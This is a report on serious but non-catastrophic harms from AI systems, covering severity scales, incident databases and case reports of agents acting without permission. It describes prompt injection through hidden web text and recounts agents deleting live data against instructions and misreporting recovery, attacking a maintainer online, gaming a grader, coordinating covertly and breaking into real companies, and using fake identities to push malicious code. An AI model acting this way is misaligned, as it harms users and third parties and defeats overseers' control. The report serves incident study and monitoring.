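# Intermediate harms from deployed AI systems: fraud, unauthorised actions by agents, and user dependence

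## What counts as an intermediate harm from AI

Intermediate harms from artificial intelligence are serious but not catastrophic harms to people, organisations or property that come from AI systems in use. They include money lost to fraudsters who use AI, damage from unauthorised actions by AI agents, and harm to people who become dependent on an AI system. The category excludes minor errors, such as a chatbot naming the wrong capital of Australia, and catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic.

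The literature has no agreed name for these harms. Researchers usually sort AI risks by cause or intention, so harms of intermediate severity are grouped with much milder or much worse ones under headings such as "misuse" or "human–computer interaction". Intermediate harms have their severity in common, so any definition has to start from a scale of severity.

### A scale of severity

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to judge 24 AI risks. They needed one scale that could cover both a data leak and a civil war, so they adapted one from two earlier schemes. It has five severity levels, with thresholds in ten areas of harm, three of which appear below.

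| Severity level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1M | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1M to $100M | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100M to $10B | From over 1 million people to widespread surveillance |
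| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100B and above | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

Intermediate harms are those at the "substantial" and "severe" levels.

The table leaves a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits none of its levels. Saeri and colleagues first set the minimum for "catastrophic" at $10 billion, but the six experts who tested the survey told them this was too low. Estimates of current damage already exceeded that sum, and work on global catastrophes tends to start at $100 billion or more. The team raised the minimum for "catastrophic" but left the maximum for "severe" unchanged. They acknowledge the gap, but judged that an extra level would burden the experts surveyed without making their answers much more precise. Since an intermediate harm is anything serious that falls short of a catastrophe, a loss in this gap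 still counts as one, at the very top of the range.

The lower boundary is harder to defend. If a retired couple lose $200,000 to a caller imitating their grandson's voice, the table rates the harm as "minor", though the money may be everything they own. A single death makes an event "substantial", the same level as a $50 million loss that a large company can absorb. Saeri and colleagues concede that the thresholds in different columns may not be equivalent. The table also has no column for psychological harm or lost skills, so it covers fraud much better than dependence on a chatbot, which registers clearly only where it ends in injury, death or lost money.

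*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes individual and local risks, catastrophic risks that affect about 10% of the world's population (roughly 800 million people), and existential risks from which humanity could never fully recover. This scheme also leaves a gap in the middle, because a harm that reached 50 million people would be too widespread to call local and far too small to call catastrophic. An event that killed two million people and harmed no one else would count as a catastrophe under Saeri and colleagues' definition but not under Grey and Segerie's.

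The level also depends on whether one counts a single incident or a year's total. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer. He suspected a trick until he joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the finance chief and several colleagues. They were deepfakes, synthetic video and audio that imitate real people. He made 15 transfers totalling about HK$200 million (some US$26 million), which is a "substantial" harm. Losses from AI-related fraud reported to the FBI came to about $893 million in a single year, roughly 35 times the Arup loss, and that total is a "severe" harm.

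Both counts are legitimate, but they measure different things. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to judge each risk over five years rather than event by event, which raises the severity ratings of frequent harms but not those of rare accidents. A severity level therefore means little unless the reader knows what period and population it covers.

### The basic terms

AI-assisted fraud is deception for gain in which the offender uses AI to write, speak, impersonate, select victims or run conversations. Saeri and colleagues use a wider category, "fraud & scams", that also includes plagiarism and humiliating sexual images. AI's contribution to a fraud is called uplift, meaning how much more the offender achieves with AI than with the means already available. A fraud can involve AI but very little uplift, as when AI writes a phishing email that a competent fraudster could have written without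 it in ten minutes.

An AI agent is a system that takes actions through tools, such as sending email, running code or moving money, rather than only producing text. An unauthorised action is one that an agent takes without permission from the person or organisation entitled to give it. Whether an action is unauthorised does not depend on its outcome. For example, an agent that reorganises a folder nobody asked it to touch has acted without authority even if the owner likes the result, although in that case there is no harm to record. None of the 24 risks in the expert study matches this definition. Depending on why the agent acted, an unauthorised action could fall under AI pursuing its own goals, lack of robustness or security vulnerabilities.

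Over-reliance means accepting an AI system's output, or delegating to the system, when one's own judgement or a check would have served better. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that it is a behaviour, not a feeling. Their example is a programmer who accepts generated code with a security hole in it, although she knows enough not to. People may over-rely on a system because they trust it or because they face a deadline, so even someone who distrusts a system can over-rely on it.

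Emotional dependence is attachment to an AI system strong enough to cause distress when the system is unavailable or to displace other relationships and duties. User dependence covers both over-reliance and emotional dependence.

### Three cases on the border

A mother who sends money after a fraudster calls her in a clone of her daughter's voice is a victim of AI-assisted fraud only. This is not over-reliance on AI, even though she believed an AI system's output without checking it, because she did not know an AI system was involved and was relying on her daughter. Ibrahim and colleagues drew the same line when they had three language models search incident reports for over-reliance. In their instructions, they excluded people deceived by AI and named voice-cloning scams as the example. The classification would change if the mother's bank had released the money because its own software accepted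 the cloned voice as hers, since the bank would then have knowingly relied on an AI system.

Sorting incidents is not easy even with written rules. In a check on 100 incidents, the models' verdict matched a human coder's in 78. The models had unanimously labelled half of the 100 as over-reliance.

The second case is a user whose agent asks whether it may delete some files. He clicks "yes" without reading, and the files turn out to be the only copies of his accounts. The deletion is over-reliance rather than an unauthorised action, because the person entitled to give permission gave it. It is difficult to decide when a careless click should count as permission. If it always does, a developer can turn every unauthorised action into a user's mistake by adding a dialog box. But requiring every click to be informed would leave very few agent actions authorised. A workable rule is that approval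 covers what the request plainly described. If the box had said "clean up temporary files", deleting the accounts would be unauthorised even though the user clicked "yes". It would also be unauthorised if the files belonged to his employer and he had no authority to delete them.

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare hotels, and one of the pages it opens contains a line, perhaps in white text on a white background, telling AI assistants to forward the user's recent emails to a certain address. If the agent forwards them, it has fallen for prompt injection, in which an agent obeys text planted in material it reads as if the text were an instruction from its user. This works because a language model receives the user's request and the page's contents as a single stream of text and has no reliable way to tell whose instructions to follow. One expert whom Saeri and colleagues consulted called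 this an architectural flaw that only external safeguards can mitigate, and added that those safeguards also make errors.

Forwarding the emails is an unauthorised action because the attacker who ordered it had no right to permit anything in someone else's mailbox. If the planted text had led the agent to pay a false invoice, the loss would look much like fraud, but the attacker would have deceived the victim's software rather than a person. Such losses seem better classed as unauthorised actions, if only to avoid counting them twice.

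### Six mechanisms of harm

Harms can be classified by cause, separately from how severe they are. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, bases such a classification on incidents, meaning recorded events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Hoffmann used more than 200 reports from the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection, and traced the chain of events in each from the use of the system to the damage. She found six recurring mechanisms and then checked them against a random sample of 200 incidents.

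Three of the mechanisms involve someone who intends harm. In harm by design, the developer intends it, as with "nudify" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people. In AI misuse, a user turns a system to ends its developer did not intend, as state-backed hackers did when they used ChatGPT for phishing. In attacks on AI systems, an attacker extracts confidential data, corrupts the system's behaviour or stops it from working. Hoffmann also includes prompt injection in this third group, though she mostly means jailbreaking, in which users persuade a model to ignore its safeguards. When the injection comes from a planted web page, the user is the victim rather than the attacker.

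The first unintentional mechanism is AI failure, in which the system makes an error, malfunctions or produces biased output. In Arkansas, an algorithm that set home care hours for disabled people miscalculated them for more than 19% of recipients. The second is a failure of human oversight, in which a person who is supposed to catch the error does not. Software that looked for cheating in an English test for immigrants to the UK flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious, a rate that should have alarmed the reviewers, but they still declared more than half of those tests invalid. The government cancelled thousands of visas as a result. The third is integration harm, in which a system works as intended but does not suit the setting where it is used. Starbucks used software to match shifts to expected customer numbers, which left employees with unpredictable hours and pay.

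Fraud, unauthorised actions and dependence do not correspond one to one with these mechanisms. AI-assisted fraud is misuse if the offender uses a general-purpose model, and harm by design if the offender uses a tool built for criminals. Outsiders often cannot tell which it was. Across all types of harm, Hoffmann could not decide between the two for 48 of her 200 incidents. The difference matters because the developer of a misused model may be willing to add safeguards, whereas the developer of a criminal tool is part of the crime. Even a willing developer's safeguards are limited. A filter that blocks phishing emails is likely to block innocent ones too, since the model has no information about how the sender will use them.

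An unauthorised action is an AI failure if the agent overstepped on its own, and the result of an attack if someone planted the instruction. In either case, human oversight may also have failed. Hoffmann describes crash investigations in which a car's autopilot handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact. An approval box that appears for the fortieth time in an afternoon probably gives the user little more protection than that handover gave the driver.

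Over-reliance is closest to a failure of human oversight, although Hoffmann writes mainly about staff who supervise a system in sensitive work, not students using a chatbot alone. Emotional dependence fits integration harm best, because the companion chatbot does what its maker intended and the user drifts away from his friends. If the maker tuned the chatbot to be hard to leave, the case is closer to harm by design. Hoffmann treats doubtful cases as unintentional unless there is evidence of intent, because outsiders rarely see how a company reached its decisions. That rule is fair for a researcher, but it may well undercount intentional harms.

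### Harm without an event

Much of user dependence can't be tied to a specific date, unlike a fraud or an unauthorised action. Hoffmann leaves out of her study how over-reliance on AI affects education and how AI companions affect human relationships, because these effects rarely show up as single incidents.

Accumulative harm is harm that builds up over many uses, none of which looks harmful alone. A year's total of fraud is not accumulative in this sense, because each fraud is already an identifiable harm to its victim. Grey and Segerie describe accumulative harm in their account of "enfeeblement", in which people hand one small mental task after another to AI. Each decision is reasonable at the time, but together they wear away the skill and confidence to manage without AI. Ibrahim and colleagues make a related distinction between over-reliance, a lapse in a particular instance, and overdependence,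 a lasting habit of letting the system replace one's own judgement and learning. They note that either can occur without the other. For example, a person who accepts only correct answers from an AI may still forget how to work them out.

People have always given up skills to tools, and few miss mental arithmetic, but Ibrahim and colleagues argue that language models differ from calculators. A calculator is highly reliable and replaces one narrow skill, usually with little at stake. Language models, they argue, still make mistakes and take over writing, reasoning and judgement, the abilities people would need to notice those mistakes. The argument has force, but part of it weakens as the models become more accurate, and it does not show that people actually lose these abilities. Someone who repeatedly delegates tasks for sensible reasons may end up worse off, or may simply have more time.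 Because there is no event to report, researchers can only find out by comparing such people with similar people who delegated less.

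## Incident databases: how cases are collected, classified and counted

Fraud and unauthorised actions at least involve specific events, which several organisations record. Human editors run the AI Incident Database, which Hoffmann used in her study of mechanisms. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, has a monitor that uses language models for nearly all of its work. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a model to classify cases already in the AI Incident Database and collects none of its own.

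### How a case gets in

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a source, usually a news article. An editor files it as a report under the existing incident for that event, or opens a new numbered incident if there is none. If a lawsuit or official finding follows months later, editors add it as another report on the same incident, so a long court case does not inflate the incident count.

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires a new incident to involve a specific event, an identifiable AI system, and harm or near harm that the system helped to cause. At least one source must support the essentials. To judge causation, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without AI. Applied strictly, that question would exclude fraud in which AI gave the fraudster little extra help.

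An event usually counts as near harm only if harm was avoided by luck, rather than by a built-in safeguard working as designed. A case in which a bank clerk stops a customer from sending money to a scammer using a cloned voice counts, but one in which a robot detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't. By the same logic, a forbidden payment blocked by an agent's own permission system would usually not count as an incident. The threshold for actual harm is low, and even a court filing that someone later corrected or an unjustified account suspension can qualify. Many incidents in the database are therefore too mild to be intermediate harms.

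The OECD's monitor collects cases from news coverage, without submissions. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it uses Event Registry, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into "events". About 1,000 events a day concern AI. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents (AI led to actual harm), hazards (it plausibly could) or unrelated. The models then label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label among its articles. Another model uses three articles from highly ranked outlets to write the summary and fill in details such as the type of harm and its severity.

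To catch duplicates, the software finds the ten existing entries most similar to a new one, and a model checks whether any describes the same event. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. A fraud trial held a year after the fraud could therefore be counted as a second incident, whereas an editor at the AI Incident Database would add it to the original one.

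MIT's tracker began as a proof of concept, which Mylius (2025) applied to the whole AI Incident Database in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. Manual classification had been slow. CSET assigned two annotators to each incident and had colleagues review their work. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reported in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that 214 of more than 750 incidents had a CSET classification. The tracker's model classifies every incident by cause, type of risk and legal risk level, and rates the severity of each of ten types of harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

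Severity is the most important rating for intermediate harms because it defines them, but people agree on it poorly. In a pilot reported in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models matched the reviewers' eventual consensus at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other. This is weak support for the tracker's ratings, because the reviewers' agreement was low and the sample was small, but it suggests that the tracker's disagreements with people come as much from the task as from the software.

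### The latest counts

The AI Incident Database had reached incident number 1618 by the end of July 2026. The true total is probably a little lower, because editors retire numbers when they merge duplicates, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* puts the tracker's coverage at 1,600. New incident numbers rose from 101 in August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025, *AI Incident Roundup*) to 148 in May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). These periods refer to when incidents were entered, and some of the harms happened earlier.

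The OECD's monitor held about 17,048 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026. Its methodology page gives the daily intake as around 10 in one place and 30 in another. Even the lower figure is about six times the recent daily intake of the AI Incident Database. Part of the gap exists because the OECD counts hazards as well as incidents, and duplicates probably explain some of the rest.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the proportion of incidents under "fraud, scams and targeted manipulation" rose every year from 2021 to 2025, though its written findings give no percentages. Systems that generate images, video or voices now account for around half of all reported incidents, but that half also includes fake nudes and political deepfakes. The rising share is weak evidence that fraud itself is rising, because the share of incidents attributed to AI systems that lacked capability or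 robustness fell over the same years, which necessarily raised the combined share of the other categories.

There is no published share for agents, and none of the tracker's 24 risk subcategories is for unauthorised actions. The October 2026 edition of the AI Incident Database's guide expands its tags for AI agent systems but doesn't require editors to research the systems behind old records. A chart of these tags by year will therefore probably show a sharp rise in agent incidents around 2026, whether or not they became more common.

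### Counting over-reliance

The only estimate of the share of incidents involving over-reliance comes from Ibrahim and colleagues. They had GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each classify 1,339 incidents in the AI Incident Database from their titles and descriptions. All three models labelled 147 incidents (11%) as over-reliance, and only these were counted. The yearly number of such incidents rose between 2015 and 2025, and over-reliance remained a persistent share of all incidents. The count covers every kind of AI, including self-driving cars, but excludes cases where people were deceived by AI-generated content.

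That exclusion makes the 11% a poor measure of misplaced belief in AI output generally. The models also had little information, because a description in the database is usually about 500 characters long. If the editor left out that nobody had checked the system's answer, the models could not detect this.

The check against a human coder suggests that the models missed many cases of over-reliance. In the published results, the models and the human each labelled 37 of the 100 sampled incidents as over-reliance, but they agreed on only 26 of them. (The paper also says the models labelled half the sample as positive, which doesn't fit the figure of 37.) The human therefore found over-reliance in 11 of the 63 incidents that the models had labelled negative. If that rate held for all 1,192 incidents the models labelled negative, they would have missed about 200 cases, more than they found. A check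 with one coder and 100 incidents isn't conclusive, but 11% looks more like a lower bound than a best estimate.

### One scam under two schemes

In August 2025, scammers allegedly used a deepfake video, fabricated images and fake news articles to make it seem that Lindsay de Sausmarez, the chief minister of Guernsey, endorsed a nonexistent investment scheme. Police told residents to ignore the posts. The AI Incident Database lists the case as Incident 1288, and its summary of the case does not mention anyone losing money. The table applies the two databases' definitions to this case.

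| Question | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What harm must there be? | Alleged harm or near harm, including to reputation | Actual harm to health, infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment |
| Does the harm to the minister count? | Yes | Only if the impersonation violated her legal rights or harmed the community |
| Does the risk to residents count? | Not without a documented near miss | As a hazard, since they could plausibly lose money |
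| Label | Incident | Incident or hazard, depending on the minister's case |

The schemes treat the minister's reputation differently, so a count of AI scams that did harm in 2025 would include this case under the first scheme but might omit it under the second.

Neither label shows how serious the case was. Its recorded financial harm is negligible on Saeri and colleagues' scale. In Incident 1067 in the AI Incident Database, someone allegedly used face-altering software on video calls to pose as creditors of FTX, the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange, and took over $5.6 million from two companies. That harm is "substantial" on the same scale, but each case counts as one incident in the total.

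### What a rising count can mean

The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = uses × harm rate × reporting rate

Suppose people use a system 10 million times a year, one use in 10,000 does harm, and the press reports 1% of the harms. There are then 1,000 harms, and an incident database that relies on press coverage receives 10 reports. The next year, use doubles and the press reports 2% of the harms, so there are 2,000 harms and 40 reports. Reports have quadrupled and harms have doubled, although the risk per use has not changed.

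Telling these apart requires a denominator, meaning the number of uses or of people exposed. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to supply one for chatbots that encourage, or fail to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They first searched the databases. The OECD's monitor returned 8 matches for the United States in 2024 and 77 in 2025, but after they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, only one individual case remained in 2024 and three in 2025.

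Mengesha and colleagues then estimated how many Americans use chatbots each week from ChatGPT's weekly user numbers, its share of chatbot web traffic and the roughly 18% of its users who are in the United States. To this they applied OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They estimated that conversations in which Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Those in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so total harm grew even though the rate of bad responses fell from 60% to about a third. The levels are hard to believe, because the team applied OpenAI's results on "challenging" conversations to all conversations about suicide or self-harm on every chatbot. The direction is more plausible, but when they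 allowed for uncertainty in their inputs, the probability that the rate fell while use rose was only 59%.

Fraud is even harder to measure. Nobody knows how many people scammers have called using cloned voices, because scammers don't disclose their calls and failed attempts go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for deepfake scams. For voice-clone fraud, they could classify the trend only by using a rough count of the people who might be targeted, which they call a weak denominator.

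The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even as they seem to get more attention. Using this share corrects for the growth of AI journalism, but the number of articles about AI is a poor indicator of how many people use it.

### What the press picks up

Both databases depend mainly on journalists, who prefer sudden and dramatic events such as a $26 million deepfake fraud. Journalists are unlikely to report on a student who slowly loses the ability to write an essay, so dependence is likely to be the most undercounted of the three harms.

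The selection also differs by country. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to classify the harms in a sample of 31,252 English-language articles from six countries. Economic and environmental risks received the most coverage overall, though much less in India and Israel than in the other four countries. Risks of human–computer interaction, which include over-reliance, received comparatively little. In the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious use and left-leaning ones about economic and environmental harm. A country's fraud count may therefore reflect the politics of its newspapers as well as the amount of fraud. The sample is also biased, because it contains only articles that were free to read.

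Neither database checks whether the stories are true. Editors at the AI Incident Database record allegations and word them as such. The OECD says it does not verify the articles. In one entry, the model labelled a report of job losses an OECD incident even though its published reasoning described the report as "unverified and anonymous".

Finally, one incident can cover any number of victims. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor can count the scandal as one incident or as one per family, and the totals differ enormously.

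### Compulsory reporting

The usual proposal is to copy aviation, where investigators study accidents to prevent them from recurring. The AI Incident Database credits this practice with part of an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. Aviation can calculate such a rate because airlines know how far they fly, but AI has no comparable measure of use. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* calls for a comprehensive policy on collecting and classifying AI incidents, to replace reliance on volunteers and unsteady donations.

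Compulsory reporting would reduce reliance on journalists, but it would not fill every gap. Paeth and colleagues note that a company's logs may be incomplete or lost, and that nobody can observe whether the harm would have happened without the AI. Compulsory reporting would probably help least with fraud and user dependence, because a developer whose model wrote a scammer's script seldom hears about the victim, and there is no event to report when a user becomes dependent. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and platform data for harms that are very common or too private to surface as incidents.

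The legal duties to report AI incidents in force in late 2026 are narrow. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU AI Office. A parallel duty covers "high-risk" systems, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amendment had moved the high-risk obligations to December 2027 and August 2028, so this duty appears to have little to apply to until then. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to a handful of leading developers and covers catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model. It might cover an agent that breaks into another company's network, but it would not cover a family's losses to a voice clone. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in 2027.

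These laws have not yet produced a usable public record. None requires regulators to publish individual reports, and the EU has no mandate to combine the reports its different authorities receive. In May 2026 Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with reporting duties specific to AI. They still relied on databases built from press coverage, and they expected current and upcoming laws to add little public data.

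## Case reports: agents that acted without permission

No law yet produces a public record of AI incidents, so detailed accounts of unauthorised actions come mainly from users who posted about their own losses and from organisations that investigated their own tests. In ordinary use, an agent runs with the safeguards its developer ships, usually on the user's own files. In a test, the organisers may switch off some safeguards and deliberately choose a difficult task, and an agent that acts without permission can harm people unaware of the test. Because these conditions are so different, the rate of misbehaviour in one setting is a poor guide to the rate in the other.

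### A taxonomy of agent-initiated harm

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), a paper on tracing agents to their owners, includes a taxonomy of agent-initiated harm. The taxonomy first separates cases by whether the operator, the person or organisation that deployed the agent, wanted the harm. Cases where the operator did are then classified by target: computer systems, individuals, groups, shared resources or other AI systems. A romance scam run by an agent, for example, is classified under individuals.

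One classification sorts harms the operator did not want by the source of the failure. In an agent-side failure, the agent misreads its goal or pursues it too far. One example is an agent told to reduce cancellations, which finds that guilt-laden messages work and harasses customers. In an operator-side failure, the operator configures the agent badly or gives it too broad a task, such as a price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to someone else's service. In an environment-side failure, outside content redirects the agent, usually through prompt injection.

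These examples are hypothetical, and real cases rarely have only one source. An agent that deletes a company's database has usually done something nobody asked for, with access it should not have had. Chocron and colleagues also list "out-of-scope actions" among operator-side failures, so an agent that broke an explicit rule could be counted as its operator's mistake. It is safer to treat the three sources as contributing causes than as mutually exclusive categories.

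### Ordinary use

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing it. He had allowed the agent to write code, but then told it to change nothing without his approval. The agent deleted the app's live database of executives and companies. It also told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Lemkin noticed the loss himself and posted about it on X. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to separate test databases from live ones.

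The agent exceeded its instructions, but the product had also given it access to live data. Much of the press coverage focused on the agent's later statement that it had "panicked". The statement is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

Amazon had a similar case in December 2025. It became public in February 2026, when the *Financial Times*, citing employees, reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a live system, and that Kiro had deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working on. Customers lost access to a tool for tracking their cloud costs. Amazon called this user error because the engineer involved had broader access than intended, and argued that any developer tool could have caused the same outage.

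In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. She asked it to suggest messages to delete and to wait for her approval. It began deleting them anyway and continued after she told it from her phone to stop, so she ran to the computer to shut it down. She thought the inbox was so large that the software had condensed the conversation to save space and dropped her instruction. If so, the model did not override her instruction, because the text it received no longer included it.

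Agents also publish material without being asked. In the same month, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the plotting library Matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an OpenClaw agent. The agent then published a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice against AI. Shambaugh described the episode on his own blog. The agent's anonymous operator had permitted it to contribute code and to blog. The operator later denied ordering the attack, but had given the agent standing instructions to hold strong opinions and not back down, which arguably invited the tone.

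The damage in these four cases was mostly small or temporary, and the user, an employee or the target made each case public. But a user may never find out that an agent has sent a file to the wrong client.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In a more serious case, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. They were being tested on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular bug in a program and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, where it could install software through an internal service but had no permission to use the internet or contact other agents.

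OpenAI let in outside investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands, had turned the software service into an improvised message board. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

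Most of these agents had started with a task they could not complete. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be broken through the specified bug. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, notes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task without solving it. They kept going because they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. They broke into Hugging Face because they thought they could learn there how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the break-in gained them nothing,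 and they could have submitted their flags on the first day.

The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. They obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied private test data into a public dataset. Agents had also taken over a test environment run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack. OpenAI's summary does not include a financial cost for any of this, so the break-in is hard to place on Saeri and colleagues' severity scale.

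Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. By then it had reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face staff reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI got its own alert on 19 July, the day agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. It connected them to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and disclosed the link publicly the next day.

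OpenAI could have caught the problem much earlier. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet. The leaders who responded when agents caused an outage in early July did not know how significant the team's observations were. Their staff closed one security gap, rebuilt the software service and restarted the tests. The rebuild happened to wipe the message board, but the agents had a new one within about a day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

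### Anthropic's three breaches

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. It disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations between April and July.

Anthropic had permitted the models to attack fictional targets in test environments that it mistakenly believed were cut off from the internet. Valverde (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner and did not think the models had deliberately tried to escape.

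In one case, the damage went beyond access. Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, put a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python code, and the package ran on 15 systems (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). Two of the three breached organisations had not noticed anything (Chan, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, 2026). These breaches might have stayed unknown if OpenAI had not been embarrassed a week earlier.

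Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI models, found the same kind of error in its own work. It had accidentally left internet access open, and some models took "offensive security actions in the real world". According to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, OpenAI disclosed the case on 4 August and Irregular issued its own statement on 14 August.

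### AISI's 122 runs

The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a hacking challenge that AISI ran 122 times with seven models in July 2026. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test.

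In the worst incident, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the volunteers who ran the project and used several invented identities to pressure a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent people files and messages, some of them malicious, and attempted prompt injection by planting instructions for other AI systems to pick up.

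The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in a secure environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI published its account on 4 August.

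The 10 runs with unsanctioned actions, out of 122, were unevenly spread across models. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. But Mythos 5's nine runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so its misconduct made theirs more likely. The 21% is therefore an unreliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would misbehave if each run started without anything left by earlier agents.

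### Causes compared

The table applies Chocron and colleagues' three sources of failure to these cases. It leaves out Irregular's, because the public account has too little detail about what the models did.

| Case | What the agent did | What the operator contributed | Content that redirected the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Deleted data during a freeze | Live data within the agent's reach | None known |
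| Amazon's Kiro | Deleted and rebuilt a live environment | Broader access than intended | None known |
| OpenClaw and the inbox | Deleted email without approval | Power to delete when suggestions would have done | None known |
| OpenClaw and Matplotlib | Published a personal attack | Instructions not to back down | None known |
| Hugging Face | Left its task to find out about the grader | Impossible tasks, flawed isolation, no live monitoring | Messages from other agents |
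| Anthropic's three breaches | Attacked real organisations | Internet access left open by mistake | None known |
| AISI's test | Deceived and pressured strangers | Open internet, faulty prompts, few stated limits | Material left by an earlier agent |

Every case has an entry in both middle columns, so the fault usually lies with both the agent and the operator. No hostile outsider planted the instruction in any of these cases. Where text did redirect an agent, another agent in the same test had written it, and Chocron and colleagues' category does not clearly cover that possibility. These cases do not show that hostile prompt injection is rare, since the victim of a successful attack may not know that an agent was involved.

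### Collections of cases

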